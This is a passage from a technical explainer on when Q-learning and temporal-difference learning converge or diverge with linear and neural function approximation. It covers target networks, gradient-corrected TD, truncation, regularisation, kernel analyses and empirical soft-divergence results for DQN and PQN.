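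The matrix can change at every step, so checking each one separately is not enough. For example, one matrix might turn (x, y) into (2y, 0) and another into (0, 2x). Applying either one twice gives zero, but alternating them multiplies a suitable starting vector by 4 every two steps. The joint spectral radius is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any sequence of matrices from the set can produce, which is 2 here.

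If the joint spectral radius for Q-learning is below 1, errors shrink to zero under every sequence of greedy policies. Under this condition, Lee and Lim construct a single norm in which every average update is a contraction, so the projected equation has exactly one solution and the average updates converge to it geometrically. In a test problem with three states and two actions, each of the eight policy matrices shrinks Euclidean distance by at least 3%, so the joint spectral radius is below 1.

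Failing the test does not prove divergence, because the test allows sequences that Q-learning would never produce. In another of their examples, the weight is multiplied by 0.397 when it is positive and by −1.304 when it is negative. The joint spectral radius is 1.304, so the test fails, but a negative weight becomes positive after one update and then shrinks to zero. The number of matrices also makes the test hard to apply. Two actions and 30 states give about a billion deterministic policies, so a direct check is feasible only for small problems or ones with special structure.

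### Features that preserve the contraction

Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, designs the features and the update so that convergence does not depend on such a test. The construction extends Gordon's averagers to data from a single trajectory and allows infinitely many coefficients, one for each point ℓ of a compact space. It uses two kinds of averaging:

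- **Reconstruction** computes the value of each state-action pair as a weighted sum of the coefficients, with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1.
- **Compression** computes each coefficient as a weighted average of values over state-action pairs, using the pairs' long-run frequencies in the data.

The combined step of reconstructing, applying the backup T and compressing again is therefore a γ-contraction with a unique fixed point, as with Gordon's averagers. The same error bound holds, where the fitting error is the error from compressing and reconstructing Q* once.

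The theory assumes compact state and action spaces, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously. The behaviour policy's trajectory must approach its long-run distribution at a uniform rate from every starting state, and each coefficient must receive at least a fixed share of the data. The result on the error rate also requires nearby coefficients to average over similar data.

After each transition, the algorithm moves each coefficient directly towards the sampled target, by an amount that depends on the observed pair's weight in that coefficient's average. One version uses this weight unchanged, and the other divides it by a running estimate of the coefficient's share of the data so that rarely updated coefficients don't slow the average motion. In both versions, the largest coefficient error falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of transitions. The constant depends on the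 number of distinct groups of similar coefficients, so a very large set of features may not need much more data if many of them behave alike.

Halving the features in the original one-state example to 0.5 and 1 satisfies the reconstruction condition, but ordinary linear Q-learning still diverges at γ = 0.9 with a reward of 1. Wang's update with a single coefficient moves θ towards 1 + 0.9θ, so θ converges to 10 and the actions have estimated values of 5 and 10. With a reward of −1, θ converges to −1.8 and the estimates are −0.9 and −1.8, although both actions are worth −10. The contraction guarantees convergence in both cases, but the accuracy of the limit depends on how well the features fit the problem.

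## Which changes to the update restore convergence?

Several changes to the update prevent divergence with linear function approximation, but they don't all converge to the same values. Gradient-corrected TD and target updates are designed to find a solution of the projected Bellman equation, so they keep whatever bias that solution has. Residual gradients, truncation and regularisation can converge even when that equation has no solution, but generally to different values.

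### Descending the squared Bellman error

TD(0) can diverge because its updates don't descend any fixed error. In the 1995 paper that contains his counterexample, Baird proposed minimising the squared Bellman error instead:

J(θ) = Σ μ(s) [ (T^π V_θ)(s) − V_θ(s) ]².

For a linear function and a fixed policy, J is quadratic in θ and has a minimum for any state weights μ(s). Gradient descent with suitable step sizes therefore converges, whether the data are on-policy or off-policy. In Kang's process, where TD(0) diverges, J has its minimum at the correct weight, θ = 0.

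The difficulty is estimating the gradient. In state s, the descent direction is a product of two averages over successors:

E[δ | s] × ( φ(s) − γ E[φ(s′) | s] ).

If both factors use the same successor, their errors are correlated, so the average of their product differs from the product of their averages. An unbiased estimate therefore needs two independent successors of the same state, one for δ and one for φ(s′). A generative model can supply both, but a trajectory supplies only one each time it visits a state. Deterministic transitions avoid the problem because every draw gives the same successor.

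A learner that uses one successor for both factors minimises the average of δ². This equals the squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of V(s′), so it penalises differences between the values of possible successors. The resulting bias occurs even when the values are stored in a table, and more data doesn't remove it. In the two-state example with returns, the true values of always playing risk are 14.06 and 17.19, but the one-successor method converges to 15.69 and 16.86.

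With features, the two-successor method can also converge to a different solution than TD does. The table uses the single feature (1, 2) from the section on linear TD, with on-policy data. Errors are root-mean-square, weighted by the policy's state distribution.

| Method | Values of states 1 and 2 | Bellman error | Error in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the true values | 8.85 and 17.71 | 1.37 | 2.18 |
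| TD(0) | 7.84 and 15.69 | 1.15 | 2.89 |
| Residual gradient, two successors | 5.34 and 10.68 | 0.87 | 6.92 |
| Residual gradient, one successor | 2.61 and 5.23 | 1.19 | 11.88 |

TD only requires the Bellman errors, weighted by the feature, to cancel. At its solution, an error of +2.75 in state 1 offsets one of −0.27 in state 2. The two-successor method reduces the overall size of these errors but makes both positive (1.87 and 0.45), and they accumulate over the effective horizon. For on-policy data, the error in the values is at most the Bellman error divided by 1 − γ, which is 8.7 here. If the features can represent V^π exactly, V^π is a solution for both methods.

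Residual gradients can also be slow. In a one-state loop with feature 1 and step size α, TD(0) removes a fraction α(1−γ) of the error per update, while the residual gradient removes α(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 and the same small α, the residual gradient needs about 100 times as many updates as TD(0).

### Gradient-corrected TD

A learner can avoid the second successor by estimating one of the two averages from earlier transitions. Gradient TD (GTD), introduced by Sutton and colleagues in 2008, stores this estimate in a second weight vector ν. TD with gradient correction (TDC) followed in 2009. With ρ for the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two policies, φ for φ(s) and φ′ for φ(s′), the updates are:

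| Method | Second weights | Value weights |
|---|---|---|
| GTD | ν ← ν + α(ρδφ − ν) | θ ← θ + βρ(φ − γφ′)(φᵀν) |
| TDC | ν ← ν + α(ρδφ − φφᵀν) | θ ← θ + βρ(δφ − γφ′(φᵀν)) |

The step size β must become negligible relative to α, so that the second weights settle before θ changes much. For example, the nth update could use α = n^(−0.6) and β = 1/n.

For fixed θ, the average update of θ in TD(0) is b − Aθ. In GTD, ν settles at b − Aθ, and the average update of θ is Aᵀ(b − Aθ). In TDC, ν settles at C⁻¹(b − Aθ), where C is the average of φφᵀ, and the average update is AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ). Both GTD and TDC therefore descend a quadratic error that is zero when Aθ = b. If A is nonsingular, they converge to the same solution as least-squares TD, whatever the signs of A's eigenvalues. In Kang's process, the average update is +0.97θ for TD(0) but −0.91θ for TDC, so the weight shrinks to zero under TDC.

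The correction restores convergence but doesn't improve the solution. With 90% safe actions in the earlier off-policy example, TDC converges to the same negative values that least-squares TD would find. TDC is also slow when A is nearly singular. With 85% safe actions, TD(0) approaches its solution at an average rate of 0.049 times the remaining error, compared with about 0.001 for TDC.

Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that TDC with eligibility traces converges with probability one on off-policy data from a single trajectory. The trace e is the decaying sum of recent feature vectors from TD(λ), now with the off-policy ratios included:

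- e ← λγρ₋e + φ, where ρ₋ is the previous step's ratio;
- ν ← ν + α(ρδe − φφᵀν);
- θ ← θ + β(ρδe − ρ(1−λ)γφ′(eᵀν)).

Off-policy traces are hard to analyse because they can grow without limit. Suppose the learner evaluates "always risk" using data in which risk has probability 0.1, so ρ is 10 after a risky action. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, each such action multiplies the old trace by 7.2. Five in a row multiply it by about 19,000, and a run can be arbitrarily long. Earlier convergence results handled this by projecting the weights back into a bounded region.

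Mahadevan and colleagues prove convergence without projection. They assume, among other things, finite state and action spaces and a behaviour policy that tries every action and can reach every state from every other. Their main new step is to bound the fast weights ν by the largest value θ has reached so far, because no bound in terms of the current θ was available. They then show that θ stays bounded and that both weight vectors converge, but the theorem gives no convergence rate.

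They also reject a 2025 proof by Chandak and colleagues, who inferred boundedness from a bound on the average squared weights. Suppose a quantity at step n is √n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise, independently of other steps. Its average square is 1 at every step, but with probability one it eventually exceeds any fixed bound. The earlier result of Liu and colleagues on linear Q-learning also bounds the average squared weights, so by itself it doesn't show that every run stays bounded.

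These guarantees are for policy evaluation. For control, Greedy-GQ applies the same idea with a maximum in the target, which makes the projected Bellman error non-convex. It converges only to stationary points, and Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) point out in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that there is no guarantee of how close such a point is to Q*.

### Holding the targets fixed

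Another fix keeps the ordinary update but computes its targets from an older copy of the weights, θ̄. In *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning*, Lee and He (2019) analyse this method for linear policy evaluation and distinguish between periodic copying, averaging, and the symmetric scheme of double Q-learning.

With periodic copying, the targets stay fixed for m updates. During that time the learner performs gradient descent on an ordinary least-squares problem, whose solution is the next iterate of projected value iteration. Each average update multiplies the distance to that solution by I − αC. If F_π is the matrix by which projected value iteration multiplies the error under policy π, the whole block multiplies the error by

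F_π + (I − αC)^m (I − F_π).

At m = 1 this is the matrix for linear Q-learning. As m grows, the second term disappears and the method approaches projected value iteration. For policy evaluation, Wu and colleagues describe the same change as a change of preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the update without changing the linear system being solved. If the projected equation has no solution, as in the one-state example with a reward of 1, the weights cannot converge for any m.

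Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives conditions for convergence in control, where the greedy policy can change between blocks. The features must be linearly independent, every state-action pair must appear in the data, and the step size must satisfy

0 < α < 2 / (largest eigenvalue of C).

If the joint spectral radius of the matrices F_π is below 1, the update converges to the exact solution of the projected equation for every sufficiently large period m. If the joint spectral radius of the linear Q-learning matrices is below 1, the update converges for m = 1. Neither result covers every period in between. The proof concerns average updates, so handling sampling noise requires the usual additional argument and suitable step sizes.

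Soft updates move the copy a fraction β of the way towards the current weights at every step:

θ̄ ← (1−β)θ̄ + βθ.

Lee proves convergence for every sufficiently small positive β under the same condition on the F_π, whether the copy moves before or after θ. At β = 0 the targets never change, so θ only solves one regression. If the copy moves after θ and linear Q-learning passes the test, the method also converges for all β close to 1. This result fails when the copy moves first, because the target is then one step old even at β = 1.

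### When a longer period helps or harms

In Lee and Lim's first example, the update converges with a period of 1 or 2 but diverges with longer periods. Each block multiplies the weight by 0 when the period m is 1, by −0.80 when it is 2 and by −1.44 when it is 3. As m grows, the factor approaches the full fit's overshoot of −4.03.

A soft update can avoid this overshoot. If the copy moves after θ, the same example converges for every β in (0, 1], even though projected value iteration diverges, so Lee's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The order of the updates also matters. At a step size of 0.15, ordinary Q-learning multiplies the weight by −0.5 at each step, but moving the copy first with β = 1 produces oscillations that grow by about 10% per step.

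With one feature and a fixed policy, no period can rescue a method that diverges for every small step size. C and F are then single numbers, and such divergence means that F > 1. The block factor is

1 + (F − 1)(1 − (1−αC)^m).

When the inner steps are stable, (1−αC)^m has an absolute value below 1, so both brackets are positive and the factor exceeds 1 for every m. In the reward-free process with features 1 and 2, F is 1.08 at γ = 0.9 with equal sampling, so longer periods only bring the growth per block closer to 8%.

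With several features, a long period between target updates can restore convergence. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) tested this on Baird's counterexample in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. TD diverged, but updating the target less often led to convergence for suitable settings. In the six-state version described earlier, with γ = 0.99, a step size of 0.1 and updates averaged over all states, periods of 1 to 4 diverge and all longer periods converge.

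The long period restores convergence because a full fit in this example is an exact backup. Single updates diverge because they change the shared weight before the separate weights have compensated. By the end of a long block, they have done so.

Wu and colleagues warn that when features are linearly dependent, more updates per target can cause divergence unless the step size is reduced. But dependence alone isn't enough to cause divergence. Baird's example has seven weights for six values, so its features are dependent, yet it converges with many updates per target. This is because every update is a combination of the states' feature vectors, so it never moves the weights in the redundant direction.

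Fixed targets also slow learning where they aren't needed. Lee shows that when every table entry is updated at each step, a block of m updates towards a fixed target multiplies the error, in the worst case, by γ + (1−γ)(1−α)^m, where γ is the discount factor and α is the step size. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, halving the worst-case error takes about 69 updates at m = 1, 103 at m = 10 and 660 at m = 100.

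### Truncating the targets

Chen and colleagues combine periodic copying with truncation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true action value can exceed 1/(1−γ), so the learner truncates every value from the old copy at ±1/(1−γ) before using it in a target. This prevents a bad fit from producing ever-larger targets.

Their theorem covers linear Q-learning on a single trajectory. It requires independent features and a fixed behaviour policy that tries every action, reaches every state from every other and doesn't visit states in a fixed cycle. After T blocks, the expected largest error in the truncated action values is at most the sum of four terms:

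- what remains of the initial error, which shrinks as γ^T;
- the error from ending each regression early, which shrinks geometrically with the length of a block;
- sampling noise, which falls roughly as √α for a constant step size α;
- an approximation error of E/(1−γ), where E is the largest gap between a backup and its truncated fit, over all representable functions within the truncation limits.

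If the last term is ignored, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. If every backup is representable, as in a table, E is zero and the method can get arbitrarily close to Q*. Otherwise the theorem allows a permanent error, and the weights may not converge to a single point.

The one-state example from the previous section, with features 1 and 2 and a reward of 1, shows both the benefit and the bias. Both actions are worth 10 at γ = 0.9, but linear Q-learning diverges under random actions. With truncation at 10 and long blocks, the weight rises from zero and settles at 6, which gives estimates of 6 and 12, and the second is truncated to 10. The largest error is then 4. The bound is 40, which guarantees nothing here because truncated values can't be wrong by more than 20.

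The theorem also requires very small step sizes. For a table with three equally visited pairs and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.000026. The theorem is useful mainly as evidence that truncation prevents divergence, and is little help in predicting how accurate the method will be on a particular problem with poor features.

### Penalising large weights

Regularised Q-learning, developed by Lim and Lee in 2024, subtracts ηθ from the average update. The limit then satisfies

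g(θ) − ηθ = 0

instead of g(θ) = 0. Lee (2026), in *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning*, notes that for large enough η, the regularised form of projected value iteration is a contraction with a unique fixed point, which is generally biased.

In the one-state example, g(θ) = 1.5 + 0.2θ for positive θ. There is no stable solution without a penalty, but a penalty of η > 0.2 creates one at θ = 1.5/(η − 0.2).

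| Penalty η | Estimated values | True values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 150 and 300 | 10 and 10 |
| 0.3 | 15 and 30 | 10 and 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| 1 | 1.9 and 3.8 | 10 and 10 |

A penalty just large enough for convergence can therefore give huge values, while a large one pulls every value towards zero.

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) combine a penalty with slowly moving target weights and project the weights onto bounded sets. Their method converges to a regularised solution. Chen and colleagues object that the method effectively solves an MDP with a much smaller discount factor, so it does not find Q* even with a tabular representation.

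A penalty with weight η multiplies a pair's usual backup by d/(d+η), where d is the pair's fraction of the data. This scales down both the reward and the discount factor. In the original two-state example, with the three pairs equally represented, any η above 0.117 reduces the effective discount factor below 2/3. The greedy policy then chooses safe over risk, which is not optimal.

Lee's geometrically averaged targets use a similar-looking formula without this bias. The method averages the results of all possible periods, giving period m a weight of (1−λ)λ^(m−1). The averaged change in the weights, Δθ, solves

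[(1−λ)I + λαC] Δθ = αg(θ).

The term (1−λ)I damps the change in the weights, while a penalty acts on the weights themselves. The change is zero at any solution of g(θ) = 0, so damping doesn't move the solution. It also can't create a solution where none exists, so it wouldn't help in the one-state example.

### Using more features than data points

Adding features can also prevent divergence with long target periods. If the features can match any set of values at the sampled states, a full fit reproduces every backup there exactly. If all successor states are also in the sample, the method becomes ordinary value iteration or policy evaluation on those states. This argument applies to Baird's example, where every state is in the sample.

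The argument fails if some successors are missing. In the reward-free process with features 1 and 2, for example, if state 1 is the only seed, the single weight matches the single target exactly, but the iteration still diverges at γ = 0.9, as shown earlier. Che and colleagues (2024) prove that target networks and over-parameterised linear functions can stabilise off-policy value estimation, but Wu and colleagues stress that the result relies on many assumptions about the features, transitions and sampling.

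A function that matches every target exactly also fits the noise in those targets. If each sampled state has only one observed successor, its fitted value depends entirely on that draw, and the solution is exact for the observed transitions even where they misrepresent the process. Exact matching also requires at least as many weights as there are distinct sampled states, so the linear function saves much less memory than intended.

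## What is guaranteed when the table becomes a neural network?

Q-learning with a neural network has no general guarantee of convergence. TD with a nonlinear function can diverge even when it evaluates a fixed policy on that policy's own data. Convergence proofs exist for networks so wide that they behave almost linearly, and for networks with normalised layers and a penalty on the weights. In practice, the values in deep Q-learning seldom grow without bound, but they can become far too large.

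### Deep Q-learning in terms of the earlier methods

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learned to play many Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Its network takes a state as input and outputs one value per action. The rest of DQN consists of methods from earlier sections:

- DQN stores its transitions in a buffer and learns from random draws (experience replay). The replayed states are its seed states.
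- Each transition has one observed successor, so the target r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is a sampled backup.
- A gradient step moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target, as the step size does in tabular Q-learning.
- A target network, which is an older copy of the weights, computes the targets.

In the fairly standard version that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues tested in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), the buffer holds a million transitions. The learner makes one update on 32 transitions every four actions and refreshes the target network every 2,500 actions. It therefore makes 625 updates between refreshes, using 20,000 draws that cover at most 2% of a full buffer. Together, these 625 updates lie somewhere between a single step of Q-learning and a full round of fitted Q-iteration.

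Every convergence result so far relies on something that DQN lacks:

| Result | What it assumes | What DQN does |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | Separate entries, shrinking step sizes | Shares weights between states, usually with a constant step size |
| Fitted value iteration with averagers | Fitted values are weighted averages of the targets | Can extrapolate beyond the targets |
| Error bounds for fitted Q-iteration | A best fit in every round, data from one distribution that covers later states | Takes a few hundred gradient steps on a buffer that changes with the policy |
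| On-policy linear TD | Fixed features, data from the evaluated policy | Learns its features, replays data from older policies and maximizes over actions |
| Target updates for linear Q-learning | Fixed features that pass a joint-spectral-radius test | Changes its features with every update |

An algorithm can still converge when an assumption of a convergence theorem fails. But DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad, and its nonlinear function approximator adds another source of instability.

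### A spiral that defeats on-policy TD

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997 that nonlinearity alone can make TD(0) diverge. Their example has three states in a ring, and at each step the process stays where it is or moves one state clockwise, each with probability 1/2. Every reward is zero, so all the true values are zero. The data are on-policy, with the process spending a third of its time in each state, so TD(0) would converge with linear features.

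The value function has a single parameter θ. Its three values always add up to zero, so they can be drawn as a point in a plane. As θ increases, this point spirals slowly outward around the origin, with angle (√3/2)θ and distance e^(εθ) from the origin, where ε is a small positive constant. At ε = 0.1, each full turn roughly doubles the values.

At γ = 0.9, a backup multiplies the distance from the origin by 0.45 and rotates the point by 60 degrees, in the direction of increasing θ. The learner can get closer to this target in two ways. Raising θ rotates the values towards it, while lowering θ shrinks them. When ε is small, rotating reduces the error faster. The average update of θ is

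(0.3375 − 0.775ε) × the mean squared value,

which is positive for any ε below about 0.44. So θ increases, the target moves ahead by the same angle, and the values grow without limit. The spiral also contains functions arbitrarily close to the correct values, at very negative θ, but the updates move away from them. At ε = 0.1, a fit that searched the whole curve would jump to an inner turn and shrink the values, whereas gradient steps can only follow the curve.

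The divergence depends on the one-way movement around the ring. If the process instead moves to either neighbour with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays, a backup shrinks the values without rotating them, so θ falls and the values approach zero.

This is an instance of a general rule. A process is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from s to s′ as often as from s′ to s. For such a process, on-policy TD is true gradient descent on

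½ Σ μ(s) e(s) [ e(s) − γ(Pe)(s) ],

where e is the error in the values. This quantity is at least ½(1−γ) times the mean squared error, so with small steps the values stay bounded for any smooth function, although they may settle at a local minimum. Most control problems are not reversible, since a game or a falling object doesn't run backwards as often as forwards.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call the example somewhat contrived and treat it as a reason to be careful with nonlinear functions, not to avoid them. They leave open whether ordinary neural networks can diverge in this way.

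### Separating the two sources of instability

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, give a test that separates the effect of off-policy data from the effect of nonlinearity. Let g(θ) be the average update. Its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, describes how the updates at two nearby weight vectors differ. If v is the direction from one to the other, a negative value of vᵀ(∂g/∂θ)v means that the updates bring them closer together. Writing x for a state-action pair, x′ for the next pair and δ for the temporal difference, this quantity is the sum of two parts:

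- **Off-policy part:** γ E[(v·∇Q(x′))(v·∇Q(x))] − E[(v·∇Q(x))²]
- **Nonlinear part:** E[δ vᵀ∇²Q(x)v]

For a linear function, the second derivatives ∇²Q are zero and the off-policy part is −vᵀAv, where A is the matrix from linear TD. In Kang's process with 99% of updates in state 1, this part equals +0.97 for v = 1, and TD diverges.

With on-policy data, the off-policy part is at most −(1−γ)E[(v·∇Q(x))²], even for a neural network. The proof is the same as for linear TD, with gradients in place of features. The nonlinear part can still outweigh the off-policy part. In the spiral at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, as multiples of the mean squared value, the off-policy part is −0.589 and the nonlinear part is +0.641. Their sum is +0.052, so nearby parameters move apart.

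Gallici and colleagues prove that TD converges to a fixed point if the sum is negative for every direction and essentially every weight vector. They also assume Robbins–Monro step sizes, weights confined to a bounded convex set, and either independent samples or a trajectory whose state distribution quickly stops depending on the starting state.

The test is stricter than necessary. If a feature appears twice, for example, moving the weights in some direction leaves every value unchanged. The sum is zero in that direction, so the test fails, although linear TD still finds the right values. Large networks usually have many such directions.

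The derivation also assumes that a fixed policy chooses the next action, so it covers policy evaluation. Q-learning instead uses the greedy next action, which changes with the weights.

### Very wide networks

One way to control the nonlinear part is to make the network so wide that training barely changes any single neuron. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, analyse a network with m hidden neurons,

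Q(x) = (1/√m) Σ b_i max(0, W_i·x),

where x is an input of length 1. Each b_i is +1 or −1 and stays fixed, and each weight vector W_i starts at a random value of length about 1. After every update, a projection keeps the combined weights within distance B of their starting point.

With B = 10 and 10,000 neurons, the typical change in one neuron's weights is at most 10/√10,000 = 0.1. Few neurons then switch between active and inactive for a given input. While none switch, Q is linear in the weights, and its features come from the random initial network. The output can still change by about 7, because thousands of small changes add up.

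Cai and colleagues use this near-linearity to extend the proof for on-policy linear TD. They show that a wide enough network approaches the solution of the projected Bellman equation at a rate of 1/T after T exact average updates, or 1/√T after T sampled ones. Wider networks also represent more functions, so for a broad class of problems the projection error vanishes as the width grows. The paper extends the result to deeper networks and to data from a trajectory.

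The required width grows quickly with the size of the values. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, values can reach 100. Producing values that large requires B of about 140, and keeping the typical change at 0.1 then requires about two million neurons. By comparison, the largest network in the 2018 experiments had 512 neurons in its hidden layer.

Cai and colleagues need stronger conditions for Q-learning than for policy evaluation. Stronger conditions are unavoidable because a nearly linear network can reproduce the linear counterexamples, which the conditions must exclude.

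### What the kernel view adds

Theorists often describe a very wide network by its neural tangent kernel,

Θ(x, x′) = ∇Q(x)·∇Q(x′),

which measures how much a gradient step at x′ changes the value at x. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training.

*Sampling Complexity of TD and PPO in RKHS* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proves error bounds for TD with a general kernel, including this one. For a wide network with one hidden layer and high-dimensional inputs, the error falls roughly as n^(−1/4) for n samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The bounds hold only if no successor is more than c² times as likely after any state and action as it is in the sampling distribution, with cγ below 1. This limits c² to 1.23 at γ = 0.9 and to 1.02 at γ = 0.99. The next state must then be almost independent of the current one, which excludes most control problems.

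St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, bring the kernel analysis closer to DQN. They allow the batches of data to change and the targets to stay fixed between refreshes, as they do with a target network. For an infinitely wide network and deterministic transitions, they give an exact formula for the values during each block. If y contains the targets for a batch X, then after training on that batch for time t,

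Q_t(X) − y = e^(−tΘ) (Q₀(X) − y),

where Θ is now the matrix of kernel values between the points in the batch. The formula also gives the value at any other input. If the matrix is invertible, long training on one batch matches its targets exactly.

This describes each regression but doesn't guarantee that the sequence of regressions converges. Suppose that states A, B and C have inputs of length 1 at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees. A ends the episode, B leads to C, and there are no rewards. The data contain transitions from A and B only. For the kernel of a network with one hidden layer, changing the value of A by a and the value of B by b changes the value of C by

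−0.45a + 1.29b.

The network extrapolates much as a straight line does. The value of A is correct after one block and does not change after that. B's target is 0.9 times the value of C, so each later block changes the value of B by 0.9 × 1.29 = 1.16 times as much as the block before. The values diverge even though the network is infinitely wide and fits every fixed target exactly. As in the earlier linear examples, this happens because C is missing from the data.

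In St-Arnaud and colleagues' grid-world test, the training loss peaks when new data arrive and then quickly returns to nearly zero. This shows that the model can fit its current targets, but not that those targets approach Q*.

All these results also leave out feature learning. A network in this regime keeps the features given by its random initial weights, whereas researchers usually attribute much of deep learning's success to features that adapt to the task.

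### How often deep Q-learning diverged in practice

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured divergence in DQN variants on 57 Atari games. They combined four kinds of target with different numbers of reward steps, network sizes and replay rules. They ran each of the 336 resulting configurations three times on each game, for 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. They called any larger estimate "soft divergence".

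No run diverged without limit. Many estimates rose above a million, but they typically fell back below 100 later.

Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding one parameter, u, to the reward-free process with features 1 and 2. The value of a state with feature φ becomes w(φ + u), and the learner adjusts both w and u. At γ = 0.9, with equally many updates in both states, w grows at first, as in the linear version. The average update of u is proportional to w²(0.6 − 0.2u), so u rises from zero towards 3, which brings the ratio of the two states' values closer to 1. Once u passes about 2.35, w starts to shrink, and both values go to zero. The nonlinear function therefore prevents divergence in this example, although it causes divergence in the spiral.

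Soft divergence was common without a target network, partly because the update takes a maximum over noisy estimates. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, had already found that DQN substantially overestimates values in some Atari games. Double DQN adapts double Q-learning by using the current network to choose the next action and the target network to evaluate it.

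Because double DQN also uses delayed targets, the 2018 study added a variant that swaps the roles of the two networks, which reduces overestimation without delaying the values used in the targets. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning and no target network, and in 33% with the swapped variant. The two methods that evaluated actions with a target network were the most stable, and double Q-learning showed soft divergence in about 10% of runs. Correcting the overestimation and delaying the targets therefore each reduced soft divergence.

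The other settings also changed the rates:

| Change | Q-learning, no target network | Double Q-learning with a target network |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 reward steps in the target | 94% to 21% | Also falls |
| From smaller to larger networks | 53% to 67% | About 10% throughout |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

Longer multi-step targets help because they bootstrap less. Prioritised replay samples transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data further from the distribution any policy would produce.

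Larger networks did not diverge less, contrary to the hypothesis that they would behave more like tables, but they did play better. Runs with unrealistic values generally performed worse, though some with estimates of around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the ranking of the actions was preserved. The best configuration used ten-step targets, uniform replay and no target network, so a target network is not always necessary for good play.

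*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) calls divergence the most common failure of deep Q-learning. This seems to contradict the 2018 result, mostly because the 2019 paper counts unrealistically high values as divergence. The threshold of 100 for soft divergence is also lenient, because true values in these games are usually much smaller. An estimate of 90 could be badly wrong and still fall below it.

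### Layer normalisation with a penalty

Gallici and colleagues show how to meet their stability test without a target network. Their method applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each input's hidden activations and divides by their standard deviation. With the scaling used in the proof, the resulting vector has length at most 1, however large the weights before it are. A final activation function, which stretches distances by at most a factor L, turns this vector into features of length at most L. The output is the sum of these features weighted by w.

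The bound on features limits the damage from off-policy data. For a direction v in the final weights, let p be the product of v with the features of the current pair, and q its product with those of the next pair. The off-policy part averages γpq − p². For any q, this is largest at p = γq/2, so

γpq − p² ≤ (γq/2)² ≤ (γL/2)² ‖v‖².

The bound doesn't depend on how the learner samples its data. In the reward-free process with features 1 and 2, the features can be halved to 0.5 and 1 so that neither is longer than 1. At γ = 0.9, with all updates in state 1, the off-policy part is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 = 0.20, just below the bound of 0.2025.

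For directions in the earlier weights, the off-policy part has an upper bound that shrinks as 1/k, where k is the width of the normalised layer. The nonlinear part shrinks as 1/√k. In a wide network, the main term left to remove is therefore (γL/2)². An ℓ2 penalty removes it by subtracting slightly more than (γL/2)²w from the average update of the final weights. The earlier weights need only a small penalty. By the theorem, the stability test then holds for every width above some finite threshold.

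This guarantee has several limits. The theorem assumes bounded weights, and the estimated values can't exceed L times the length of w. It gives no formula for the required width. It needs smooth activation functions, which excludes the common function max(0, y) because of its kink. Its formulas cover only policy evaluation. The bound above holds for any next action, so the argument may well extend to greedy actions, but that would need a separate proof.

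As in regularised linear Q-learning, the penalty also changes the fixed point. Suppose a single state gives a reward of 1 and leads back to itself, its features have length 1, and L = 1. With the earlier weights held fixed, the final layer converges to a value of

1/(1 − γ + (γ/2)²).

This is 3.3 at γ = 0.9, where the true value is 10, and 3.9 at γ = 0.99, where the true value is 100. This example would converge without a penalty, but the theorem requires one because it covers every sampling distribution. Even without a penalty, convergence to a fixed point of TD does not bound the error in the values. Gallici and colleagues recommend adding the penalty only when normalisation alone fails, and at first only to the final layer.

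### Tests without a target network

On Baird's counterexample, layer normalisation combined with a small penalty made TD converge. The penalty made relatively little difference by itself. Normalisation produced most of the improvement but wasn't enough alone, which is consistent with the remaining term in the proof. An earlier analysis by Yue and colleagues (2023) had concluded that normalisation would be enough.

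Gallici and colleagues then built PQN (parallelised Q-network), a version of deep Q-learning without a target network or a large replay buffer. PQN runs many copies of the environment at once and learns from the latest batch of transitions. They mainly compared it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that adjusts a policy directly.

- **Atari:** On a set of ten games, PQN scored higher than PPO and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. It also beat double DQN after the same number of frames, with 780,000 gradient updates compared with 12.5 million. On all 57 games, it needed another 100 million frames to match the median score of Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. It reached human-level scores in 40 games. Training took a few hours per game, compared with about three days for Rainbow.
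- **Craftax:** In this open-ended survival game, PQN with a recurrent network scored 16% after a billion steps, compared with 15.3% for PPO. The two took similar amounts of time to train.

These results show that deep Q-learning can work well at scale without a target network, but they don't test the theorem directly. Outside Baird's example, PQN was stable with normalisation alone, although the theorem also requires the penalty. The Atari results come from only three runs per game.

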